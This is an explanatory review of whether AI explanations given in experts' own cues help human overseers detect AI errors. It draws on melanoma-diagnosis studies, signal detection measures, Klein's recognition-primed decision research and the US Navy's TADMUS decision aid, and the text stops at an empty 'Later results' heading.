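# Explaining AI decisions in experts' own cues: does it help people catch the errors?

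## What is an explanation in expert cues, and what counts as catching an AI's error?

AI systems advise people in medicine, law, finance and other fields where mistakes can have serious consequences. Usually the system makes a recommendation and a person accepts or overrules it. Laws and ethical guidelines around the world call for this kind of human oversight, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that it depends on people reliably detecting the system's errors. A recommendation alone gives people little information for detecting errors, so developers have added reasons, and some have expressed them in the vocabulary that experts in the field already use.

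In skin cancer diagnosis, for example, a dermatologist examines a magnified photograph of a mole (a dermoscopic image), and an AI system classifies the mole as melanoma, the cancer that causes most skin cancer deaths. In the simplest version, the screen shows only the word "melanoma". The dermatologist can compare that with their own diagnosis, but if the two differ, nothing on the screen helps them decide which is wrong.

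A heatmap is a coloured overlay marking the parts of the image that most influenced the output. It shows where those parts are but not why they mattered, so the dermatologist has to supply the reason. If the heatmap highlights the lower left of a mole, the dermatologist tends to look there, find something suspicious, and assume that the system relied on it, according to *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024). But the system may have relied on a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark in the same region, since both can be correlated with melanoma in the training images despite having nothing to do with the disease.

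In the third version, the screen lists "grey patterns" and "black dots or globules in the periphery" and outlines each one. Chanda and colleagues built a system of this kind. It looks for a list of features that dermatologists recognise and outputs "melanoma" when it detects at least two of the melanoma features.

Features like these are *cues*, which are observable features that an experienced person uses to judge what kind of situation this is. For a naval officer watching a radar screen, a cue might be that an unidentified aircraft is climbing. The third display is an *expert-cue explanation* because it gives the system's reasons as cues that experts in the field use. A heatmap is not an expert-cue explanation, even when it highlights a cue. Heatmaps and other image-based explanations are more common, though. The review *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based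 diagnostic tools* found 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer, of which 17 used image-based explanations and eight used text in concepts familiar to dermatologists.

The dermatologist in all three versions is the *overseer*, used here in the narrow sense of the person who sees the system's advice and can accept or overrule it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an eye on AI* that notions of human oversight lack a common foundation, and other writers also use "overseer" for people who monitor a whole system without seeing individual cases.

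### Faithful explanations and aligned explanations

An explanation in expert cues can look good for two reasons that are easy to confuse. It may be *faithful*, meaning that it correctly states what the system's output depended on, or *aligned*, meaning that its reasons agree with what experts in the field believe. Either property can occur without the other. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) varied the two properties independently in an experiment on trust. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, they point out that researchers often judge explanations by alignment and overlook faithfulness. In each of the cases below, the output is "melanoma".

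| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned** | The displayed reason is an irregular pigment network. The output did depend on the network. | The displayed reason is an irregular pigment network. The output depended on a ruler beside the mole. |
| **Unaligned** | The displayed reason is the ruler. The output did depend on the ruler. | The displayed reason is a patch of normal skin. The output depended on the pigment network. |

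The dangerous cell is the top right, where the explanation is aligned but unfaithful. A dermatologist can check whether the mole has an irregular pigment network and whether such a network suggests melanoma, but can't tell from the mole whether the network influenced the output. The explanation therefore passes every check the dermatologist can make, and the dermatologist becomes more confident in a system that responds to rulers. The system may be right about this mole, but it can then be wrong about the next patient, whose harmless mole also has a ruler beside it or whose melanoma does not.

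Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, make the same point about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a "plausible but unfaithful" explanation may be the worst case in that setting. By plausibility, they mean how convincing an explanation is to people, which for an expert audience comes close to alignment. They also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, since an explanation simplifies the thing it explains, and they would rather have researchers measure degrees of faithfulness than classify explanations as faithful or unfaithful.

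The bottom row is mostly safer, although it looks worse. A faithful explanation that points to the ruler is embarrassing for the developer but very useful to the dermatologist, because it gives a specific reason to set the verdict aside. The risk in the bottom right cell is that the dermatologist may reject a sound recommendation because of a nonsensical explanation, but at least the nonsense is visible.

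An explanation can help people catch errors without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text classifier with an explanation tool that highlights random meaningful words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the classifier works. Better decisions therefore don't prove that an explanation is faithful, so an expert-cue explanation needs both an experiment on error detection and a separate test of faithfulness.

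### Why accuracy, trust and agreement are poor measures

*Error detection* means telling the system's wrong outputs from its right ones. Most of the obvious experimental measures fail to separate this from simply rejecting more outputs, right and wrong alike.

Team accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct, goes up whenever the system improves, even if the overseer accepts every output. When it goes up because of the overseer, they may have become better at recognizing errors, or they may just have shifted to a level of suspicion that happens to produce more correct decisions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that these two possibilities call for opposite changes to the design.

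A different problem with trust ratings is that they can barely change while a system's accuracy collapses, even when people often overrule it. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, had 48 physicians and final-year medical students classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. Over four blocks of ten recordings, the researchers lowered the system's accuracy from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then zero. Average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03. Afterwards, 12.5% of the participants reported without prompting that they had noticed the decline, and the figure rose to only 37.5% when they were asked directly. Yet in the final block, where every recommendation was wrong, participants still classified 58% of the recordings correctly, which means they overruled the system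 more than half the time.

Agreement with the AI rises whether people accept more of its good advice or more of its bad advice. In the 2024 melanoma study, trust and agreement both increased when clinicians saw named features, but diagnostic accuracy did not measurably change. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) later found that accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. None of these results alone shows whether anyone got better at spotting the AI's wrong outputs.

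### Measuring error detection

Two rates come much closer to measuring whether people catch an AI's errors. *Overreliance* is how often an overseer accepts the system's advice when it is wrong, and *underreliance* is how often they reject it when it is right. Both are needed because an overseer can reduce overreliance to zero by rejecting everything.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1950s to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, combines the two rates in a principled way. Langer and colleagues proposed it as a framework for human oversight, covering both unfair and inaccurate outputs. Earlier work, such as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), had already used it to model people who work with automated classifiers. Langer and colleagues added the focus on the overseer, whose "signal" is an error by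 the system.

The theory assumes that every recommendation arouses some amount of suspicion in the overseer. Wrong recommendations arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap. The overseer flags a recommendation when suspicion passes some threshold. A flag on a wrong recommendation is a *hit*, and a flag on a right one is a *false alarm*, so the hit rate is one minus the overreliance rate and the false alarm rate is the underreliance rate. Two numbers then describe the overseer:

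- Sensitivity: *d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)
- Criterion: *c* = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity is the distance between the two groups as the overseer perceives them, and a *d′* of zero means that the overseer cannot tell them apart at all. The criterion is the position of the threshold. A high positive *c* belongs to someone who needs a lot of convincing before flagging anything. (The sign depends on what a researcher counts as a signal. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a negative *c* means a tendency to *accept* advice, so numbers from different papers need care.)

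Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, each a choice between two diagnoses, and 20 of them are wrong. An overseer reviews them all twice, once without explanations and once with them, and flagging a recommendation switches it to the other diagnosis.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations flagged, of 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Right recommendations flagged, of 80 | 8 | 24 |
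| Overreliance | 60% | 40% |
| Underreliance | 10% | 30% |
| Sensitivity *d′* | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Criterion *c* | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Correct final outcomes, of 100 | 80 | 68 |

Without explanations, z(0.40) is −0.253 and z(0.10) is −1.282, which gives a *d′* of 1.03. With explanations, the values are 0.253 and −0.524, and *d′* drops to 0.78. The overseer became much more willing to flag any advice, and slightly worse at telling good advice from bad. A paper that reported only overreliance would present this as a success, because the overseer caught 50% more errors.

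The first column shows 80 correct outcomes, but someone who accepted all 100 recommendations without reading them would also have got 80. The overseer's eight needless reversals cancel out the eight catches, so team accuracy does not reflect either.

One might object that twelve catches are still better than eight if a missed error is a missed melanoma. That is a fair point, and the theory has a place for it. The best threshold depends on how common errors are and on what each kind of mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which the overseer should flag a recommendation once the evidence favours "wrong" over "right" by a factor of

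β* = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [(V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M)]

Here V_CR is the value of leaving right advice alone, V_H is the value of catching an error, and C_FA and C_M are the costs of a false alarm and a miss. With 80 right and 20 wrong recommendations, and all four values and costs equal, the factor is 4. An overseer with a *d′* of 1.03 would then maximise accuracy by using a criterion of about 1.35. They would flag about four of the 20 errors, miss about 16, and end up with between 81 and 82 correct outcomes out of 100.

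If a missed error matters four times as much as a needless reversal, the factor falls to 1 and the best criterion is zero. Without explanations, the overseer would then flag about 14 of the wrong recommendations and 24 of the right ones, which is two more catches than with explanations and the same number of false alarms. A hospital that wanted to catch more errors would have done better to leave out the explanations and ask the overseer to be more suspicious.

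The formula for *d′* assumes that suspicion varies equally within both groups, which may not be true in real data. Small samples also make *d′* imprecise. With only 20 wrong recommendations, the standard error of each *d′* in the example is roughly a third, so one person's results couldn't establish a difference of 0.25. In a short test, an overseer may also catch every error, which gives a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. Researchers usually correct for this by adding 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors.

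People's criterion can shift without a noticeable change in their accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people word puzzles and asked whether a given theme was present, with different kinds of AI support or none. A hit in this study means finding a theme, not catching an AI error. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to answer "present" than people without AI. Their criterion was 0.19 lower, or 0.34 lower if they also saw an explanation. Participants who knew more about the task were more sensitive, but their criterion was no different.

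### How researchers measure reliance

Few experiments report anything like this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that set out to measure whether people rely on AI advice appropriately. The most common measure, used in 16 studies, was the accuracy of final decisions. Thirteen studies reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance. The review's list of measures includes neither *d′* nor criterion.

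In principle, a reader could work out both from the overreliance and underreliance rates, but the definitions make this difficult. In the formulas that Raees and Papangelis collected, the denominator for both rates is the number of cases in which the person and the system initially disagreed, whichever of them was right. The overreliance rate can therefore fall simply because people initially disagreed with correct advice more often.

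About half of the studies use a newer pair of measures, which require the person to decide once before seeing the advice and once after. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their answer when they were right at first and the system is wrong. Relative AI reliance is how often they switch when they were wrong at first and the system is right. Recording the first decision makes sense because someone who accepts bad advice may already have made the same mistake, in which case the advice did not mislead them. But the measures leave out every case in which the person and the system start with the same mistake, where an explanation that exposed the system's bad reasons might do the most good.

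These studies are also limited as evidence about expert cues because 20 of the 22 recruited novices. Most of these measurements therefore come from people who had no expert knowledge to check an explanation against.

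## How do experts use cues to judge a situation and notice that a judgment is wrong?

An expert overseer can compare the cues in an AI system's explanation with similar cases from years of experience, which the novices in most reliance experiments cannot do. How well this works depends on how experts use cues in their ordinary work. One of the best-known accounts of how they use them came from interviews with firefighters in the 1980s.

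### The recognition-primed decision model

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues wanted to know how fire commanders choose between options under extreme time pressure. According to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, the first fire chief Klein interviewed said the interview would be short because he didn't make decisions.

Other commanders gave similar answers. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 officers about 32 difficult incidents. The officers had 23 years of experience on average. The researchers counted a decision point wherever an officer could have acted differently, even if the officer hadn't thought of an alternative. At 127 of the 156 decision points, the officers recognised the situation as a familiar type and did what usually worked for that type. They compared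 options at 18 points and had to invent an option at the other 11.

From these interviews came the *recognition-primed decision model*, in which experienced people recognise a situation from cues and act on the first workable option. Klein describes it in a chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993), using a fire in a four-storey apartment building as an example. The commander saw no smoke at the front of the building. He walked round the side and saw through a basement window that a laundry chute was burning. He took this for a vertical shaft fire that had only just started, and that recognition gave him four things:

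- **Relevant cues:** how far the fire had climbed up the chute.
- **Expectancies:** his crews would be able to get above the fire in time.
- **A plausible goal:** put the fire out before it spread.
- **A typical action:** send hoses to the first and second floors.

If there is time, the expert tests the action by *mental simulation*, imagining how it would unfold and looking for problems. In another incident, a commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman hanging face down from a sign support on a highway overpass. He first thought of the standard rescue harness, but it fastens from the front, and he could see that turning her over would endanger her and his crew. A rescue strap had the same problem. He then thought of the belt firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens from behind with a single buckle. He ordered it, having considered all three options in less than a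 minute.

The belt was made to fit over a firefighter's coat, so it was too big for the woman, and she slipped out of it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander had used mental simulation to find the flaws in the first two options, but it had not shown him the flaw in the third. He realised only later that a simple rope would have worked better.

Klein distinguishes three variations of the model. In the simplest, the expert recognises the situation and acts at once. In the second, the expert first simulates the action mentally and, if it fails, modifies it or moves on to the next most typical one. In the third, if the situation is unfamiliar or events violate the expert's expectations, the expert looks for more information and reassesses the situation before choosing an action.

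The evidence for the model has some weaknesses. It comes largely from people's memories of events, and the first study did not formally test whether different researchers would classify the same decision the same way. Klein also admits that the commanders might have compared options unconsciously, although he puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks so. The figure of about 80% is at the high end, partly because the first study counted trivial decisions. When Klein's group left those out of a second study of fire commanders, recognition accounted for 58% of experts' decisions and 46% of novices'. Among tank platoon leaders in their first ten days of training, the figure was 42%.

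Firefighters also relied on recognition less often when they lacked relevant experience. One of the fires in the original study burned for almost a week at an oil pumping station, and the local firefighters had never dealt with anything like it. They relied on recognition at only 10 of 22 decision points, compared with 117 of 134 in the other incidents. ShadowBox Training quotes only the 117 of 134 figure and treats the pumping station fire as atypical. That fire may be more instructive for AI oversight than the others, since an overseer might most need to catch mistakes in unusual cases.

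### How a violated expectancy reveals a mistake

Expectancies are the part of the model that matters most for detecting errors. If a commander has judged a fire correctly, certain things should happen next, and if they don't, the judgment is probably wrong.

In one incident, an officer led his crew into a burning house, found what looked like the source of the fire at the back, and sprayed it with water. The water had less effect than it should have. The house was also getting very hot but stayed strangely quiet. He did not know what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues concluded that the cue was the mismatch between the heat, the noise and the effect of the water, which normally go together.

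At a burning plastics factory, another commander aimed his hoses at the source of the smoke and waited for it to turn white, as it should within 30 to 60 seconds if the water is reaching the fire. The smoke didn't turn white, so he concluded that the fire was further inside.

Neither commander could have found his mistake in a list of the features that were present. At the factory, the telling cue was that the smoke did not change colour. This is a problem for expert-cue explanations, which usually list features the system has detected and leave the overseer to notice which expected features are missing.

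Only three of the 156 decision points involved a mismatch that made the commander reassess. The study therefore shows that experts can catch their own mistakes this way, but not how often they do.

People can also notice warning signs and carry on. Barton and Sutcliffe (2009) called this pattern *dysfunctional momentum* in their research on wildland firefighters. According to the summary of their findings in *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues*, the commanders usually noticed the cues that called for a change of plan, but were too absorbed in the developing situation to stop and work out what those cues meant.

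Recognition also affects what people look at. In the apartment fire, the front stairway seemed unimportant while the commander thought he could contain the fire. Then his crews reported that the fire had passed the second floor, and he saw smoke coming from under the roof. He decided that the whole building was at risk, and the stairway became the main escape route. A mistaken judgment can therefore direct attention away from the cues that would correct it.

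### How researchers find out which cues experts use

Before a system can explain its decisions using experts' cues, someone has to find out what those cues are. Textbooks contain some of them, but experts pick up others through experience and often can't name them when asked. Psychologists use a family of methods called *cognitive task analysis* to identify them.

One of these is the *critical decision method*, which Klein's group developed. The interviewer asks for a real incident that tested the expert's skill and listens to the whole story without interrupting. The interviewer then puts the events on a timeline and asks about each decision point, for example what the expert was seeing, hearing or smelling, or how a novice might have behaved differently. *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues* used this method with 30 firefighters in Britain and Nigeria and collected 41 cues, from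 the colour of smoke to the behaviour of a crowd.

Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) held similar interviews with 22 experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care. The nurses could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that they described a range of cues and patterns when asked about particular babies. Some of the cues had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a different hospital later confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training programme. A system that named only textbook cues would have left out some of the cues these nurses relied on.

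Experts know more than which cues to look for. For *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) interviewed 19 nurses about necrotizing enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease in newborns. Almost every early sign, such as a swelling belly, has a harmless explanation when it occurs alone. Nurses who saw one or two of these signs became slightly concerned and looked for others, including signs of infection such as a change in colour or more frequent pauses in breathing. If they also found signs of infection, they usually called a doctor or the nurse in charge. Late signs, such as a hard or discoloured belly, needed immediate attention. The textbooks often listed all the signs together, without separating early from late.

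Militello expected the 14 highly experienced nurses to use different strategies from the five less experienced ones, but found few differences. She suggests that two years of nursing may be enough to learn the strategies. With only five less experienced nurses, the study could easily have missed a difference.

Naming a cue may also fail to convey it. At the plastics factory, firefighters reported that the roof felt "spongy", a sign that fire was burning underneath. The commander went up to check for himself, because all roofs can feel spongy to inexperienced people. Similarly, an AI explanation that cites an "irregular pigment network" helps only an overseer who can tell an irregular network from a regular one.

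The reasons experts give may be wrong, because people often describe their own decisions inaccurately. Kahneman and Klein treat interviews with experts as evidence for inferring how they judge, not as a direct record. The distinction between faithful and aligned explanations therefore applies to people too. A nurse may sincerely name a cue that every colleague would endorse, although her judgment depended on something else. Interviews about remembered cases also can't show how often the same cues appear in babies who stay healthy.

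### Building a story when no pattern fits

Recognition requires a familiar pattern. Without one, people who have a large amount of interrelated evidence may use *explanation-based reasoning*, in which they build a story that accounts for the evidence and base their decision on it. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed this theory by studying jurors and describe it in another chapter of the book edited by Klein and colleagues.

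A juror hears evidence from several witnesses, out of order and with gaps. According to the theory, the juror arranges it into a story about what people wanted, what they did and what happened as a result. The juror also learns the possible verdicts from the judge and picks the one that best matches the story. People trust a story more if it is complete, consistent and plausible, and if no other story explains the evidence equally well.

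Pennington and Hastie tested whether jurors' stories cause their verdicts or only justify them afterwards. Mock jurors listened to a recording of 100 statements from a murder trial, 50 for the prosecution and 50 for the defence. The researchers changed only the order of the statements within each side's evidence. The statements followed either the order of the events, which makes a story easy to build, or the order in which witnesses had testified.

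| Prosecution evidence | Defence evidence | Voted guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Story order | Witness order | 78% |
| Witness order | Witness order | 63% |
| Story order | Story order | 59% |
| Witness order | Story order | 31% |

Conviction rates on the same evidence differed by 47 percentage points, depending on which side's story was easier to follow. In an earlier experiment, people were also more likely to "recognise" statements that fitted the story behind their verdict, including statements they had never heard. Someone who has accepted a story may therefore be a poor judge of whether the evidence contained everything the story needs.

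Pennington and Hastie don't think people always reason this way. Someone comparing a few independent facts can weigh them, and a doctor who has seen a pattern many times can recognise it immediately. The book's opening chapter describes a banker with agonising pain in his face. An emergency doctor suspected stress from work, and a dentist replaced two fillings. Both explanations were reasonable but wrong. A neurologist took less than five minutes to recognise trigeminal neuralgia, a nerve disorder.

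Experts also build stories when an expectancy fails, sometimes with terrible results. In 1973, an Israeli general tried to work out why a Libyan airliner had entered Israeli-controlled airspace. He was willing to believe that it was lost until it appeared to prepare for landing and then fled west. He treated his failure to think of an innocent explanation as evidence that there wasn't one, and had the plane forced down. It was a lost passenger flight, and more than 100 people died. Klein writes that even in hindsight it is hard to name a better strategy.

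### When expert recognition is reliable

Klein, known for studying experts who were right, worked with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for studying people who were confidently wrong, to find out where they disagreed. They largely agreed about when to trust an expert's intuition. They adopted a definition by Herbert Simon, who had studied chess masters: "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition."

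Kahneman and Klein argue that this kind of recognition is reliable only if the environment is regular enough for cues to predict what will happen, and the person has had a proper chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting and much of medicine are fairly regular, but long-term political forecasting is so irregular that even decades of experience don't make anyone good at it.

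Misleading feedback can be worse than none. In the early twentieth century, one physician was known for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

Skill in one task may not carry over to another, even within the same job. Auditors, for example, can be good at checking accounts but poor at spotting signs of fraud. This matters for AI oversight because diagnosing a mole and judging whether an AI has misdiagnosed it are different tasks. A dermatologist may have examined thousands of moles but had little feedback on which of an AI's recommendations were wrong. If they accept a verdict of "harmless" and nobody removes the mole, they may never learn whether the AI was wrong.

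When cues are only weakly predictive, an expert's disagreement with an AI may not be a good sign that the AI is wrong. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared professionals' judgments with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, the professionals did better in eight, and the two did about equally well in 65. Rules have an advantage in such settings mainly because they apply weak cues consistently.

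Experts can't tell from their confidence when to trust their own judgment. Kahneman and Klein think experts can be good at noticing that something doesn't fit, but poor at telling which of their own intuitions are faulty. People often feel confident because their information is consistent, regardless of its quality, so several weak cues that agree can make them more confident than the cues justify.

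### Two opposed predictions

This psychology supports two opposite predictions about what happens when an AI system gives its reasons in expert cues.

The first is that named cues help people catch errors, and catch them faster. Suppose a system advises a nurse that a newborn's feeding trouble comes from an immature digestive system, and gives a swelling belly and milk left in the stomach as its reasons. The nurse can check both, and if the belly isn't swollen, she has found a mistake she would have missed with the advice alone. Recognising the pattern should also bring expectancies to mind. An immature digestive system wouldn't explain a change in colour or more frequent pauses in breathing, so if she sees those, she should reassess. Designers who build aids around expert recognition, as the US Navy did, assume something like this.

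The second prediction is that named cues make errors harder to catch. Both of the system's reasons may be true, and together they fit a familiar, usually harmless pattern, but they are also early signs of necrotizing enterocolitis. A nurse working alone would have had to search for cues and might have found the others. Here the system has selected the cues for her, and their agreement tends to raise confidence. She may recognise the pattern and stop looking. Klein himself warns that recognition can lead to "tunnel vision" when the task is to imagine the worst thing that could happen.

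Which prediction holds may depend on the type of error. If the system reports a cue that isn't there, an overseer who looks for it can catch the error. If the cues are real but the system didn't account for something important, the overseer has to look beyond the list, and having the list may make that less likely. If the system relied on something irrelevant, like the ruler beside the mole, checking the displayed cues won't reveal it.

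In signal detection theory, the first prediction is that sensitivity (*d′*) will rise. The second is that people will need more evidence before they flag anything, which raises the criterion (*c*), and that sensitivity will fall if the displayed cues draw attention away from the ones that would reveal an error. Both predictions could be true in a single experiment. An experiment that included only misreported cues would favour the first prediction, and one in which every displayed cue was accurate would be unlikely to support it.

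## What did the US Navy find when it built a decision aid on expert recognition?

In July 1988, the captain of the USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a threat and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The year before, the captain of another American warship, the USS *Stark*, had judged that an approaching aircraft was no threat and held his fire, and members of his crew died in the attack. With a hostile aircraft as the signal, the *Vincennes* incident was a false alarm and the *Stark* incident was a miss. Simply making captains more or less willing to shoot would have helped prevent one kind of disaster but made the other more likely.

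The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its central hypothesis, set out by Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996) in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, was that officers would make fewer errors if their displays followed the strategies experts already use. The researchers therefore based a decision aid on the recognition-primed decision model and explanation-based reasoning, and tested it with experienced officers.

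### How officers judge an unknown aircraft

The aid was for the commanding officer and the tactical action officer, who together decide whether the ship should fire. They judge each *track*, or radar contact, from about a dozen pieces of information, few of which are conclusive alone. An aircraft above 20,000 feet is generally not a threat and one below 10,000 feet is more worrying, but many fly in between. A low aircraft may slow down to get better targeting information or for an innocent reason.

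The designers relied on an analysis of how officers handle this task, which Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) summarise in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*. In 87% of the information exchanges involved in assessing a situation, officers matched the features of events to past experience, and in 12% they built a story to explain what they saw. They chose a response by recognising a tactic that fitted the rules of engagement 94% of the time.

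These figures resemble Klein's for fire commanders, but every exchange counts equally, however much depended on it. The 12% may matter more than its size suggests, because officers build stories when the evidence is contradictory or incomplete, which is also when they are most likely to mistake an airliner for an attacker.

In simulator tests with the Navy's existing displays, officers made many memory errors. They confused track 7003 with track 7033, forgot whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and attributed their own ship's actions to the wrong track. Some also kept their first assessment of a track throughout a scenario, whatever they learned later.

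### Matching displays to ways of thinking

The designers wanted to leave decisions to the officers. In *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison distinguish "command" displays, which give an instruction without reasons, from "status" displays, which describe the situation and give the reasons. They preferred status displays because an officer who saw only the word "engage" would have to work out the reasons before giving the order. Officers who reviewed early designs had also asked for the raw data.

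| Display | What it showed | What it supported |
|---|---|---|
| Track profile | An aircraft's past altitude and range, plotted with the reach of both sides' weapons | Recognising the situation |
| Comparison to norms | Coloured squares showing whether each of eight features fitted a typical threat or non-threat | Matching features |
| Response manager | Planned actions, with the earliest and latest useful time for each | Recognising what to do next |
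| Basis for assessment | The evidence and assumptions behind the aid's assessment | Building a story |
| Track summary, priority list and alerts | Current data on one track, and a ranking of the most important ones | Memory and attention |

The aid gave advice, although its designers did not want it to make decisions. It classified tracks as threats or non-threats and ranked them by priority. Hutchins and colleagues imagined an officer doubting an entry on the priority list and turning to "basis for assessment" to find out why the aid had ranked that track so high. People who oversee AI systems today do something similar when they check a system's advice.

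### The "basis for assessment" display

For a selected track, this display showed the aid's current assessment (threat, non-threat or unknown). It also listed the evidence for and against that assessment, the missing information, and the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept the assessment.

Suppose the aid assessed an aircraft as a threat. The display might list its low altitude and its course towards the ship as evidence for, and its position in a commercial air corridor as evidence against. The type of radar on board might be unknown. The assessment might also assume, as in an example from Morrison and colleagues, that the aircraft was carrying a weapon. An officer who noticed that assumption could send a friendly aircraft to look. The officer could also check how well the same data supported a rival assessment.

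Besides the detected cues, the display showed an officer which information was missing and which facts did not fit. An ordinary list of detected features would leave out a missing cue, like the smoke that failed to turn white at the plastics factory.

It was also meant to be faithful, since it showed the data the aid had used to make its assessment. This is much easier with a simple algorithm than with a neural network.

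The designers followed Pennington and Hastie in constructing one explanation for each possible conclusion. They meant each explanation to account for all the data, with assumptions to cover anything that contradicted the conclusion. An earlier version, which Rummel (1995) describes in *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System*, also listed the assumptions required to accept each hypothesis. The designers expected officers to become more critical once they saw what each conclusion required them to assume. But an officer who had already decided that an aircraft was hostile might use these assumptions to explain away the counter-evidence.

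### The experiment with eight teams

Morrison and colleagues tested an early version of the aid with eight expert teams in a simulator. Each team worked through four peacekeeping scenarios, two with only its usual displays and two with the aid added. The scenarios had a very large number of tracks, many of them ambiguous, and gave teams little time to deal with them. The researchers balanced the order of the scenarios and conditions across teams.

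At set points, the researchers asked the officers which tracks were of greatest interest and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. With the aid, the officers identified significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through the scenarios. The aid made no difference late in the scenarios, perhaps because the critical tracks had become obvious by then.

Experts also scored the teams' actions against the rules of engagement. Teams with the aid were significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. They were no more or less likely to warn tracks or to illuminate them with radar, which can seem provocative.

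The researchers had predicted that officers who understood the situation better would delay provocative actions. They report that several experts questioned whether warnings and illuminations were good measures in these scenarios, because a commander who understood the situation might reasonably hold back. That may be true, but this explanation came after the results, so it carries less weight than a successful prediction would.

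The teams also talked less. The paper's abstract reports significantly fewer communications to clarify the tactical situation, but in the detailed results, the significant drop was in exchanges of sensor data. Clarifications overall did not differ, although some kinds became less common, including questions about speed and altitude.

The officers rated the aid's usefulness at 5.97 out of 7 on average. They thought "basis for assessment" helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to read it. They also rated it highly for avoiding attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft, but the experiment did not measure whether it prevented any.

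The officers did not like the "comparison to norms" display or use it as the designers had intended, so the designers dropped it from the next version, DSS-2. This fits poorly with the theory behind the aid, because matching features was by far the officers' most common strategy. "Comparison to norms" was also the display that most resembled the lists of named features in the melanoma studies.

The officers did like the track profile, which also supported feature matching but left the matching to them. Perhaps experts want to see the data and recognise patterns themselves, and have less use for a machine's report that a pattern is there. But the paper doesn't say why the officers disliked the coloured squares, which may just have been poorly designed.

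### What could have caused the improvement

The aid as a whole probably helped experienced officers notice important tracks sooner, but the experiment doesn't show whether the reasons on the screen contributed, because every team with the aid had all the displays at once. Morrison and colleagues say they lacked the resources to measure each display's contribution.

Better access to raw data could explain much of the result. Officers who had struggled to remember whether an aircraft was climbing could now see its altitude history and an arrow showing the trend. The observers also found that officers mostly looked at the upper half of the screen, which contained the track summary, the track profile and the response manager, while "Basis for assessment" was in the lower half.

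The aid's priority list could also explain the higher score. The researchers asked officers to name the most important tracks while the aid was displaying its own ranking. If that ranking agreed with the five experts, a team could have scored well by reading out the top entries, without understanding the situation any better.

The researchers also did not plant wrong assessments to see whether officers would catch them. For example, they could have had the aid classify an airliner as a threat and compared how often officers accepted the mistake with and without "basis for assessment". Without such cases, nobody can calculate overreliance or *d′* from the experiment.

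Teams could also have taken more defensive actions because they had a lower threshold for defending the ship. The paper does not rule this out, because it does not report how often teams defended themselves against harmless tracks. The number of warnings and illuminations did not change, which is weak evidence against a general rise in suspicion.

The statistics are also weaker than they look. The tests that the paper describes in detail appear to treat the 32 runs as 16 independent pairs, although only eight teams took part. Runs by the same team are likely to resemble each other, so this method can make a chance difference look significant.

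The officers asked to be able to override the aid's priorities and threat assessments, presumably because they sometimes disagreed with them. This hints at what a test of error detection might have found, but the experiment cannot show whether the officers were right to disagree.

### Later results

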